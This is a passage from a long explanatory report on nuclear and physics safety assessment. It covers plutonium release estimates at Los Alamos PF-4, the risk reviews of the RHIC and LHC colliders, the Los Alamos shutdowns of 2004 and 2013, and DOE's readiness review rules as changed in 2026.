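They also modeled smaller particles. Soil from around Rocky Flats, a former bomb-core factory near Denver that had a major fire in 1957, contained plutonium particles about one-fifth the size DOE had assumed. Smaller particles can travel farther and stay in the lungs longer. With these particles and the winds of one October night, plutonium in the model spread over Santa Fe and parts of Albuquerque and caused up to 210 deaths.

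Other data from Rocky Flats suggested that just over 5 kilograms could escape. A release that size on the same October night could cause as many as 3,200 cancers and about 1,000 deaths. The scientists put the cost of cleaning up the land at up to $150 billion. Philippe said the harm could be 10 to 100 times worse than the government's estimates.

Part of this difference comes from comparing DOE's average with the result for one particularly bad night. But people who rely on a worst-case analysis need to know about that night, and an average doesn't show it. The particle size and the larger release challenge DOE's figures more directly. DOE had used a handbook based on data from the 1960s to the 1980s, before researchers published their findings from the Rocky Flats fires.

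There are also reasons to be cautious about the higher figures. Rocky Flats had no fire suppression system like the one workers are installing at Los Alamos. Some of the sealed boxes for handling plutonium at Los Alamos can now withstand an earthquake. Steven Hanna, an expert in atmospheric physics who was not involved in the study, approved of its modelling software but said the scientists could have accounted more fully for statistical uncertainty. The study is about how bad a release could be, and most people consider the chance of one tiny.

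A spokesperson for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of DOE that runs the weapons programme, replied that PF-4 had several layers of protection and was "one of the safest places in the country" during a natural disaster. That may be a reason to think a release is unlikely, but it does not address the study's points about particle size or the amount that could escape.

The dispute bears on DOE's decision not to upgrade the ventilation at PF-4. For decades the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board recommended an upgrade so that the ventilation could capture fine plutonium particles after an accident, but in 2022 DOE said this would cost too much. DOE's *Independent Assessment of Safety System Management at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026) lists the ventilation as "safety significant", a grade below the "safety class" confinement system it works with. DOE reserves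 the higher grade for equipment it relies on to protect the public, so it is counting mainly on the confinement system to keep plutonium inside. If the scientists are right about how much plutonium could escape, the case for better ventilation is stronger than it looked when DOE rejected the upgrade.

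## Brookhaven's collider and the risk of a catastrophe without precedent

The scientists who disputed DOE's worst case at Los Alamos could draw on data from an earlier plutonium fire. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, had to assess the risk of an accident that had never happened and would have destroyed the Earth. The laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which sends gold nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring and smashes them together at almost the speed of light. For an instant, the collisions recreate the kind of matter that filled the very early universe.

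A bounding analysis of the energy in the machine couldn't rule out a catastrophe. A single collision involves less energy than a batter hitting a baseball, but people feared it could start a chain reaction that consumed the surrounding matter.

### How the question arose

In early 1999 *Scientific American* ran an article about the collider, and worried readers wrote to ask whether the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the July issue that it could not. He added that it might produce "strangelets", lumps of a hypothetical kind of matter, but that these would not be dangerous. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016), a law article, attributes the start of the public alarm to this attempt at reassurance.

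Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the possible disasters. In an interview, another of the four, Robert Jaffe, called the safety question absurd and said Marburger feared the laboratory's reputation would suffer if he ignored it. The Harvard physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson thought the concern was fair.

Berkeley had faced a similar question in the 1970s, when its physicists planned to collide heavy nuclei in the Bevalac accelerator. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recalls that a committee met behind closed doors and produced a one-page report in May 1979, about five years after experiments with lighter nuclei had begun. When he later asked the director's office for a copy, the office had no official record of it. Brookhaven published its review, so outsiders could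 find the mistakes in it.

### Black holes, a new vacuum and strangelets

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) considered three possible disasters. It quickly dismissed black holes because, even on generous assumptions, gravity in a collision would be only about 10⁻²² as strong as needed to form one.

In the vacuum scenario, empty space is not in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision could push it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. But cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have already collided with one another about 10⁴⁷ times at comparable energies, in places close enough for any such change to have reached us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the reviewers put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

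Strangelets took up most of the review. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down, and a strangelet would also contain many of a third kind, the strange quark. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. It could then capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process until it had consumed the planet.

Strange matter could cause a catastrophe at the collider only if it were stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough to do harm, their most stable charge were negative, and a collision could make one. The reviewers considered each of these unlikely, especially the last. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace.

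They also used experiments on how nuclei form when particles stick together to estimate the odds of producing a negative strangelet. Each extra proton or neutron makes a lump about 50 times rarer, and they assumed each strange quark makes it another 5 times rarer. A negative strangelet with the mass of 20 protons would need about 22 strange quarks, which puts the odds at one in 10⁴⁶ collisions, or a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over the life of the collider.

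### Bounds from the Moon and the stars

Physicists can't calculate the properties of strange matter reliably, so the reviewers also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to block cosmic rays. Over 5 billion years, iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times, at energies typical of an older Brookhaven accelerator. None of these collisions has turned the Moon into strange matter.

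However, a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates flies onward and may break up before it can grow. At RHIC two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. To allow for this, the reviewers counted only one lunar collision in a million, which left 10²² collisions. If the chance of a dangerous strangelet were more than 10⁻²² per collision, the Moon should already have produced at least one. Multiplying 10⁻²² by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives an upper bound on the total risk of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 1 in 50 billion.

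Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), physicists working at the European laboratory CERN, avoided the problem of speed in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by studying the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet nearly head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in the gas that forms new stars and eventually blow those stars apart. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years. The physicists used this rate to calculate an upper limit on the risk of 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 1 in 50 million over ten years.

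Both arguments have gaps. If collisions made strangelets only at rest, those made on the Moon would all have broken up. If strangelets lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decayed before a star could form, the stars would provide no evidence either. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" and relied on theory instead. They also pointed out that a gap in the evidence doesn't make a disaster more likely. Kent (2000) examined such gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* and agreed that they did not affect the theoretical arguments.

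### How small is small enough?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked whether the bounds would be good enough on their own. He multiplied the probability by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get the expected number of deaths. The table gives this number for each of the main bounds.

| Evidence | Collisions assumed to be dangerous | Bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
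|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon | Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon | Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | None | No limit |
| Stars | Heavy nuclei such as gold or lead, if stars explode | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Stars | The same, if stars and planets change very slowly | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

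These are upper limits, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. But anyone who relies on a limit alone has to be willing to proceed even if the risk equals the limit. He doubted the government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

He compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which allowed a risk of about one in a million a year for events that might kill around five people. To keep expected deaths at the same level, the yearly risk of killing everyone would have to be about 10⁻¹⁵. Even the best lunar bound is some 2,000 times weaker. He suggested that the limit should be nearer 10⁻²² if future generations count too.

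Nobody had set an acceptable level of risk before the physicists did their calculations. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the reviewers gave a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the risk and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase, refined their calculations and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek authorisation again based on the new version. In April 2003 its website still directed readers to the old version.

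Dar and colleagues had also claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But their limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year adds up to 1 over that period, so their result is compatible with the collider destroying the Earth within it.

De Rújula replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He was right that the result does not predict 120 deaths, but it can be compared with other risks that governments accept or refuse. Other physicists proposed an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if it is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid, a risk of roughly one in a billion a year. Kent answered that a natural risk does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on other people. He took more seriously the argument that the research might bring large benefits. Such benefits could justify taking a risk, but they could not show that the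 risk was negligible, which is what Brookhaven had claimed.

Brookhaven's theoretical arguments, which Kent deliberately left aside, were a better defence. If they are sound, the weakness of the bounds hardly matters, but it is difficult to decide how much to trust them.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The probability that matters is then:

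P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound adds just under 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the physicists lowered their estimate to 10⁻²⁰, the total would still be about one in a million, because almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

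A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all checked papers as closely as the leading journals do. Weapons designers make mistakes too. In 1954 a Los Alamos team expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

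Johnson gives an example from NASA, which put the chance that a software error would send its plutonium-powered Cassini probe into the Earth's atmosphere at 3 in a trillion. Cassini passed the Earth safely in August 1999. A few weeks later NASA lost a Mars orbiter because some of its software used the wrong units.

The calculation based on exploding stars has around 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each, there is about a 0.3% chance that at least one is wrong. Ord and colleagues say this easily overshadows the calculated risk, but 0.3% is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance that the Earth is destroyed. If 1 in 100,000 such failures meant catastrophe, the possibility of error would add a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁸, slightly more than the ten-year bound. If only 1 in a billion did, it would add a negligible 3 × 10⁻¹². Brookhaven's theoretical arguments support a low figure,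 because even if the star argument failed, strangelets would still have to be stable, negatively charged and possible to make. But nobody has a reliable way to choose the fraction of failures that would mean catastrophe.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in using the Earth's survival as evidence that the collider was safe. Nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year. The corrected argument was reassuring in this case, but the collider had run for five years before anyone noticed the flaw.

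Some critics say this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, with no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection about AI, which has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray record, and answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

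### CERN's reviews of 2003 and 2008

CERN's managers commissioned two reviews of the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva. A panel of outside experts reported in 2003 that the collider posed no danger. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), had five authors, four of whom worked in CERN's theory division.

The second review made better use of separate arguments. By then, under some theories with extra dimensions of space, the collider could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once, but nobody had observed this, so Ellis and colleagues considered what would happen if they did not evaporate. Electrically charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and both have survived. Neutral ones could pass through the Earth, but very dense stars would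 have stopped them. Any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago.

Ord and colleagues praised this approach because each argument applies if the one before it fails. They still thought the case was incomplete. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in it was 1 in 10,000, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for a figure that low.

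CERN could also use results from RHIC. Brookhaven's collisions had produced particles in the proportions expected from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, which made strangelets look even less likely. CERN planned to check the furnace model again with its first thousand or so collisions of heavy nuclei. The plan resembles working up to an experiment in steps, except that the reviewers presented the check as a confirmation rather than a condition for continuing.

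CERN did not set an acceptable risk in advance either. The 2008 review found "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gave no overall probability. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote it, gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Such a figure describes the risk only if the chance that the argument is flawed is almost as small.

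### Who could have said no

At Brookhaven, the director who wanted to start the collider chose its reviewers. DOE owned the laboratory and was judging the risk of its own experiment. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had no say because the collider was not a defence facility. The CERN physicists offered a second opinion, but Johnson notes that CERN was planning a similar experiment, which a delay at Brookhaven might also have held up.

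The courts were a weak check. The law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes policy judgements of this kind and provides only for damages afterwards, which would be useless if the catastrophe had killed everyone. Judges could have reviewed the decision under administrative law, but Johnson thinks they could easily have avoided doing so. By 2016 Brookhaven had upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

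Johnson wants courts to hear such cases. Kent wants society to agree on risk limits in advance and experts with no stake in the experiment to do the analysis early. Fixing a limit first would at least stop reviewers from calculating a risk and then calling it acceptable, however high it is. Finding experts with no stake is harder, because many people who understand heavy-ion collisions want to see the results. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another try to show that the danger is real. This would use the physicists' knowledge while giving some of them a reason to look for flaws, but someone other than the laboratory director would still have to decide whether the assessment was good enough.

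## Los Alamos in 2004 and 2013: stopping work and proving readiness to restart

Two directors of Los Alamos National Laboratory stopped work and then had to decide what would prove that it could safely resume, whereas Brookhaven's director had to decide whether an experiment was safe enough to start. In 2004 Peter Nanos, a retired vice admiral, halted almost the whole laboratory. In 2013 Charles McMillan halted work with nuclear materials in one building.

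### The halt of July 2004

On 7 July 2004 two computer disks of classified data appeared to be missing from Los Alamos. A week later a laser partially blinded a 20-year-old student who was not wearing the required eye protection. On 16 July Nanos suspended everything except work he considered critical. He even closed the cafeterias, according to The Scientist's *Los Alamos science on hold*.

GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), written for Congress, gives the laboratory managers' reasons for such an extensive stand-down. The managers said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. They also cited a rise in reportable safety, security and environmental incidents, from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004.

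By mid-August there were reports that the missing disks, half of the case for the halt, had never existed, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004). The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that DOE confirmed this in January 2005 but still cut the University of California's fee for running the laboratory by $5.1 million, leaving it about a third of the $8.7 million it could have earned. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), DOE's weapons agency, called the handling of classified material unacceptable and the safety weaknesses "of even greater concern", according to SpaceWar.

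### How the laboratory released its work

In the days after the halt, laboratory managers and NNSA's local office divided the work into 384 activities and gave each a risk level.

| Risk level | Activities | Examples | Conditions for restart | When almost all resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | A supervisor met each employee, who also completed set reading and training. An associate director approved | By mid-August 2004 |
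| 2, moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial jobs | The group assessed itself and a review board checked the result. The director and NNSA's local manager approved | Late August to November 2004 |
| 3, high | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified disks | The same as level 2, plus an independent review of the facility | October 2004 to February 2005 |

The review board had 15 members, drawn from the laboratory's senior managers and NNSA's local office. For work with classified disks, the groups also needed approval from the Deputy Secretary of Energy.

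In their self-assessments, the groups identified 430 problems that they had to fix before restarting and 3,047 that could wait. The laboratory destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and similar items and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 guarded libraries. These were real improvements, although the laboratory had already begun reducing the number of disks in 2003.

The evidence for restarting was much weaker at the lowest risk level. A supervisor can confirm in a meeting that an employee has read the rules and promises to follow them, but not that the employee will do so. This mattered little for office work, which posed little danger. But it's hard to see why 341 low-risk activities had to stop for a month for these meetings, unless the director mainly wanted to show that he was serious.

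Some of the most dangerous work never stopped. Managers could exempt an activity if it was critical to the laboratory's mission or necessary for safety and security, and NNSA then supervised it more closely. Explosives tests for urgent weapons programmes continued under exemption and did not get full approval until May 2005, nine months after most of the office work resumed. An employee stayed in Greece to calibrate radiation detectors for the Athens Olympics. The laboratory also shipped nuclear fuel to France for a test, because officials said missing the shipment would cost $1 billion and cause a delay of several years.

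### Two estimates of the cost

Los Alamos estimated that the halt cost $121 million, but NNSA estimated $370 million. GAO found that neither estimate was accurate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time people spent on the halt.

The difference came mainly from how each side counted the costs of a group that had partly resumed work. In GAO's example, a group has labour costs of $10,000 a day and spends 40% of its time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. Los Alamos counted $6,000 a day as the cost of the halt once the low-risk work resumed, and $1,000 a day once the moderate-risk work had resumed too. NNSA counted the full $10,000 until all work had resumed. It also included far more of the cost of management and other support. If Los Alamos had included comparable support costs, its method would have given about $155 million.

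NNSA called its cost figure an upper limit. GAO thought the laboratory's figure was too low, partly because it left out the months that the review board's members had spent on the restart. The true cost was probably between the two. When NNSA asked for corrected time records in December 2004, the laboratory replied that correcting them would take more than 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million, and NNSA dropped the request. GAO recommended that contractors set up separate accounting codes for any future halt.

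Almost all the affected programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, according to their managers. They did so partly by dropping less important tests and leaving scientists less time to analyse the results of the others. The stoppage also affected other organisations. Sandia could not build 300 neutron generators, weapon components that cost $75,000 each, because Los Alamos could not supply a part. Some international nuclear inspectors went into the field without a training course they should have taken at Los Alamos.

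### The dispute over "cowboy culture"

Nanos told his staff that some powerful people in Congress thought scientists could not be trusted. He said the flouting of rules had to stop, however many people he had to fire, and added, "If I have to restart the Laboratory with 10 people, I will." Another official described "a sense of entitlement" at Los Alamos and complained that people who did something wrong just moved to another job there, according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine. The laboratory fired a laser physicist, David Cremers, over the student's injury and the alleged cover-up. That autumn, Physics Today reported that he was preparing an appeal and that his colleagues were collecting money for other scientists' legal costs.

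Brad Holian, a theoretical physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years, answered the charge with accident statistics. *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?* (Holian, 2004) compares injuries and illnesses per 100 person-years of work at DOE's laboratories and in industry. He found that from 2000 Los Alamos had a lower rate than comparable DOE laboratories and even than DuPont, a chemical company known for its safety record. He also noted that Sandia and a DOE office in Albuquerque had recently reported missing disks without anyone blaming a cowboy culture.

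The laboratory's managers replied on Physics Today's letters page, in *Los Alamos Workers Debate the Lab's Safety, Morale, and Leadership* (2005). McAtee (2005), the head of health and safety at Los Alamos, wrote that the laboratory's rate was 1.9 in July 2004, against an average of 1.7 for DOE's 27 research contractors. The laboratory's rate had fallen from 6.0 in 1996 to 1.5 in 2001 before rising again. David Herbert, a safety consultant to the laboratory, wrote that 250 to 300 people a year still suffered significant injuries. He warned of a "trap of expertise", in which people who know a hazard well come to underestimate it.

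Holian (2005) replied that Los Alamos should be compared with laboratories that did similar work. At the end of 2003 the injury rate was 1.9 at Los Alamos, 2.3 at Oak Ridge, 3.2 at Sandia and 3.3 at Livermore. McAtee's average included many laboratories that handle neither plutonium nor high explosives. If Herbert was counting the same kind of injury, the difference between 1.9 and 1.7 was about 30 injured people a year at a site with roughly 14,000 workers.

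Holian had the stronger argument on ordinary injuries, since the figures are not evidence that people at Los Alamos were unusually careless. But most recordable injuries are minor, and a laboratory can have few of them and still handle plutonium badly. Matthews found that across DOE, reported injury rates had fallen while the number of serious accident investigations had not. Holian claimed that Los Alamos also had a better record on serious incidents than Livermore or Sandia, but the rates he published combined all recordable injuries.

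Holian also had evidence that the halt itself had done harm. The laboratory's injury rate was 2.0 for the first half of 2004 but 2.5 for the first nine months. If people worked about the same number of hours each month, the rate for July to September must have been around 3.5. He suggested that the stress of rushing to meet restart deadlines was partly to blame. One quarter is too little to prove this, but injuries rose even though the most hazardous work had largely stopped.

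He said the halt had devastated morale and would drive away young scientists. Managers needed the scientists' help to find hazards, but Nanos had threatened to close the laboratory over any further infraction, which gave people a reason to keep quiet. But NNSA's local manager told GAO that the halt had been appropriate and that safety culture was less rigorous at Los Alamos than at other DOE sites.

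A narrower halt might have achieved most of the same improvements. Only 43 of the 384 activities carried more than a low risk. If Nanos had stopped only those and the work with classified disks, he could have required the same self-assessments without accusing everyone else. The University of California lost sole control of the laboratory in June 2006, when Los Alamos National Security, LLC, took over as contractor. But GAO later noted that DOE had decided in 2003, before the halt, to open the contract to competition.

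### The plutonium rods and the loss of specialists

If workers put too much plutonium too close together, they can start a nuclear chain reaction, known as a criticality accident. The burst of radiation can kill people nearby, though it would not destroy a city. The safe amount depends on the shape and spacing of the plutonium and on what surrounds it. Water, for instance, slows neutrons and reflects them back, so an amount that is safe when dry may be dangerous if a pipe leaks. Criticality analysts work out the limits for each operation.

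In August 2011, technicians in PF-4, the plutonium building at Los Alamos, placed eight plutonium rods together on a table to photograph them. They nearly started a chain reaction, according to *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll*, an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation. The technicians had not planned the job properly or obtained approval for it, and they broke the limits posted at the workstation. They also responded wrongly when the mistake was discovered. The safe response is to leave the room and call a specialist, since even a hand near the plutonium can reflect neutrons back into it.

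According to the Center, several important engineers who had warned the laboratory to take better precautions left because of the incident. The chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board later sent the Energy Secretary a staff report on what followed (Winokur, 2013). Over 18 months starting in 2012, the laboratory lost most of its criticality analysts. It calculated that it needed 17, but it had two full-time and two part-time analysts, plus three part-time subcontractors.

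Losing them was especially damaging because Los Alamos had relied on their personal knowledge. In 2005 NNSA had found that this reliance did not meet its requirements, and the laboratory had promised a written criticality analysis for every operation. In 2007 the laboratory discovered that its limits for some PF-4 storage rooms allowed enough fissile material to start a chain reaction. In 2013, 110 of the building's 419 operations with fissile material still had no adequate analysis.

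### The pause of June 2013

The Board's staff visited in May 2013 and found that operators usually worked from signs at their workstations instead of written procedures. Most procedures left out the criticality limits, and some signs were unclear. Labels on containers typically gave a tracking number and the type of material but not its mass. The building had 15 criticality infractions in the first half of the year, as many as in all of 2012.

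The visitors found one of these infractions themselves, a container in a part of a glovebox where no fissile material was allowed. Staff correctly left the room and called the criticality specialists. But at a meeting the next day, several operators and production managers argued that it was not an infraction because the glovebox held no liquid at the time. They may have been right that the immediate danger was small, but they were asking to set aside a limit after breaking it.

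The laboratory paused work in that room, and on 27 June McMillan extended the pause to the whole building, according to the Los Alamos Study Group's *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4*. Workers could still move material as needed to make it safe and stable, according to Davis and Verhaagen's (2013) weekly report for the Board. McMillan's pause was much narrower than Nanos's halt, and it followed the laboratory's own criticality rules. Under those rules, if procedures, controls or discipline were inadequate, the only safe course was to stop until someone had corrected them.

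### What it took to restart PF-4

Los Alamos restarted operations one at a time, following a process that the National Nuclear Security Administration (2013) described to the Board that December. Operators first checked that the criticality documents described the work correctly and that they could follow the controls. They then walked through the procedure to check that it worked as written. Staff put the criticality limits into the procedure, and a criticality analyst reviewed the new version. Finally, staff collected the evidence in a notebook for McMillan or a senior manager to approve. The laboratory also had to correct signs and labels and give operators refresher training.

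By late November the operators had walked through all of the roughly 300 procedures they expected to need. They also found that about 280 of the documents setting criticality limits needed changes or would benefit from them, which created a large backlog. McMillan let other managers release some operations with no more than 520 grams of material, but he kept the decision on larger quantities of plutonium solution for himself.

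The few remaining analysts could not keep up. Los Alamos borrowed specialists from other laboratories and brought back retired ones to train newcomers, but DOE's experts estimated that building up the staff would take three to five years. If the laboratory had kept its analysts, the pause might have been much shorter.

In June 2016 the contractor was still preparing to restart the last group of planned activities, which used high-temperature chemistry to process plutonium, according to a trade report posted by the Los Alamos Study Group. The Center for Public Integrity described a shutdown of nearly four years for some important operations. Its *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* disputed the claim by NNSA and the laboratory that they had fully restarted the building.

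This restart had a better basis than the one in 2004 because the evidence concerned the particular operation that would resume, and the operators helped produce that evidence, the kind of involvement Holian had wanted. But the pause came late. A team McMillan appointed to study the infractions concluded that many of the underlying problems were not new. NNSA promised a separate analysis of why both it and the laboratory had waited so long to act.

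### How a readiness review works

The contractor also needed a readiness review for some operations. In this formal check, people outside the project confirm that staff, equipment and procedures are fit for hazardous work to begin. In the order that applied in 2013, the U.S. Department of Energy stressed that a review is meant to verify readiness, not achieve it, so managers who count on the reviewers to find remaining problems have not finished preparing.

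DOE rewrote this order in September 2024 and again on 5 August 2026. Under both versions, a contractor needs a review to open a new nuclear facility, convert an old one to a new nuclear purpose or move a facility into a higher hazard category. It also needs a review to restart work after a long shutdown or a major modification, or after a DOE official has stopped it for safety reasons. DOE managers can require a review in other cases. A contractor does not need one after a short routine interruption, such as planned maintenance, if its staff follow approved procedures.

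The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) order *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) required two reviews in most cases, one by the contractor and one by DOE. Each wrote a plan for its own review, and the official who would approve the restart had to approve both plans. The contractor's managers certified that the facility was ready, and the contractor's team checked that it was. The contractor then corrected the problems the team had found and sent DOE a "readiness to proceed" memorandum with the evidence and a short list of unfinished work.

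DOE's local managers verified this before a second team, chosen by a DOE team leader, began its own review. The second team also judged whether the contractor's review had been good enough. In a few cases the two reviews could run at the same time, but not when a DOE official had ordered the shutdown.

Reviewers have to understand the technical subject, the facility and the methods of assessment. Under the 2024 order, they could not assess work they were directly responsible for. The contractor's reviewers were therefore independent of the project but not of the company that wanted to restart it. DOE's second review partly compensated for this lack of independence.

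Under the current order, the reviewers examine 12 core requirements for the contractor, including discipline in following procedures, criticality safety, training, fire protection, emergency drills and the building's safety analysis. DOE's reviewers add two about DOE's local office, on the competence of its staff and the quality of its oversight. For each topic, reviewers normally use examination results, interviews and demonstrations to judge whether there are enough qualified people and whether those people know their work.

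PF-4 would have failed a readiness review in early 2013 on staffing alone, because it had only a fraction of the criticality analysts it needed. But DOE requires these reviews only when work starts or restarts, and PF-4 had been running all along. Readiness reviews therefore offer little protection against a gradual decline.

Reviewers classify each finding as pre-start or post-start. Pre-start findings are problems that could make operations unsafe from the first day, so the contractor must resolve them before work begins. If operators cannot carry out an emergency drill, for example, that should be a pre-start finding. Post-start findings are longer-term weaknesses that the contractor may resolve later under an approved plan. This lets work begin before everything is perfect, but it also puts pressure on reviewers to classify an awkward problem as post-start. A reviewer who disagrees with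 the team's conclusion can add a minority opinion to the final report, which goes to the official who decides whether work can start.

### What DOE changed in August 2026

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026) replaced the usual pair of reviews with a single one. DOE does the review if a DOE official approves the restart, and the contractor does it if a senior contractor official approves the restart. The document also moved several decisions from DOE to the contractor. The table compares the rules for a Category 2 facility such as PF-4, where an accident could have serious effects across the site.

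| Situation | Who approved under the 2024 order | Who approves under the 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| New facility other than a reactor | The head of the DOE programme | The DOE official who approves the facility's safety analysis, or a delegate |
| Restart after a DOE official ordered a shutdown for safety | A DOE official at a similar level to the one who ordered it | The DOE official who approves the safety analysis, or a delegate |
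| Restart after a long shutdown | The head of the DOE programme or a delegate, after 12 months | A senior contractor official, after 24 months |
| Restart after a major modification | The head of the DOE programme or a delegate | A senior contractor official |

DOE stopped applying the order to Category 3 facilities, where an accident would have serious effects only close by. It also weakened the independence rule for its own teams. The leader still cannot assess work he or she is directly responsible for, but other members need only avoid doing so "to the maximum extent possible". DOE expects a normal review to take three weeks, with one week for documents, one on site and one to write the report.

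There is a reasonable case for fewer reviews. Two teams may ask the same people the same questions, and DOE's local office knew about many of the problems at PF-4 but had failed to stop the decline. The contractor's team still has to test every core requirement or justify leaving it out, and DOE must agree to the review plan.

But the new rules would work poorly in a case like 2013. McMillan worked for the contractor, so his pause was not a shutdown ordered by a DOE official. The contractor could now review and approve a similar restart itself, even after three years, unless DOE's managers stepped in. That contractor had left more than 100 operations without adequate criticality analyses. The 2024 order would have required DOE to approve a Category 2 restart after so long a shutdown and to test the contractor's evidence in a review of its own. In 2026, DOE has also left other checks to contractors'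 self-assessment.

The change came as DOE was pressing Los Alamos to make more plutonium bomb cores. Horwath reports in *Federal memo urges increased plutonium pit production at LANL* that a February 2026 memo from an NNSA official called for changes that would let the laboratory produce at least 60 a year. Greg Mello, who runs the watchdog Los Alamos Study Group, told Horwath that the laboratory and NNSA were loosening safety rules. The memo predates the new order and does not prove that DOE changed the reviews to speed up production. Still, a contractor official who has to meet a production target now has more power to decide that a plutonium operation is ready. The new order does not take effect at a site automatically, because any earlier version already in the contract binds the contractor until DOE amends the contract.

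## Contractor self-assessment and the rule changes of 2026

DOE employs far fewer people at each laboratory than the contractor does, so federal officials can watch only a small part of the work. For the rest, DOE relies on the contractor to find, correct and report its own problems through its contractor assurance system.

### How a contractor checks itself

DOE described what it wanted from these systems in a 2011 oversight order, O 226.1B. The contractor has to begin with self-assessment. A laboratory division might pick one activity, such as electrical repairs, watch several jobs and compare them with the rules. A separate assurance office usually runs wider reviews and checks the quality of the divisions' self-assessments.

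Staff enter each problem in a tracking system, with a severity grade, a person responsible and a deadline. If the problem is serious, they must look for the cause and later check whether the correction worked. Tracking also helps them notice patterns. If three machine shops each report a missing guard in the same month, the fault may lie with whoever buys or maintains the machines.

Managers track results with metrics such as injury rates, overdue repairs and the share of problems corrected on time. They can spot trends quickly this way, but people can improve the metrics without making anything safer. A manager who is marked down for late corrections may set easy deadlines, or mark a problem as corrected after only sending everyone an email about it.

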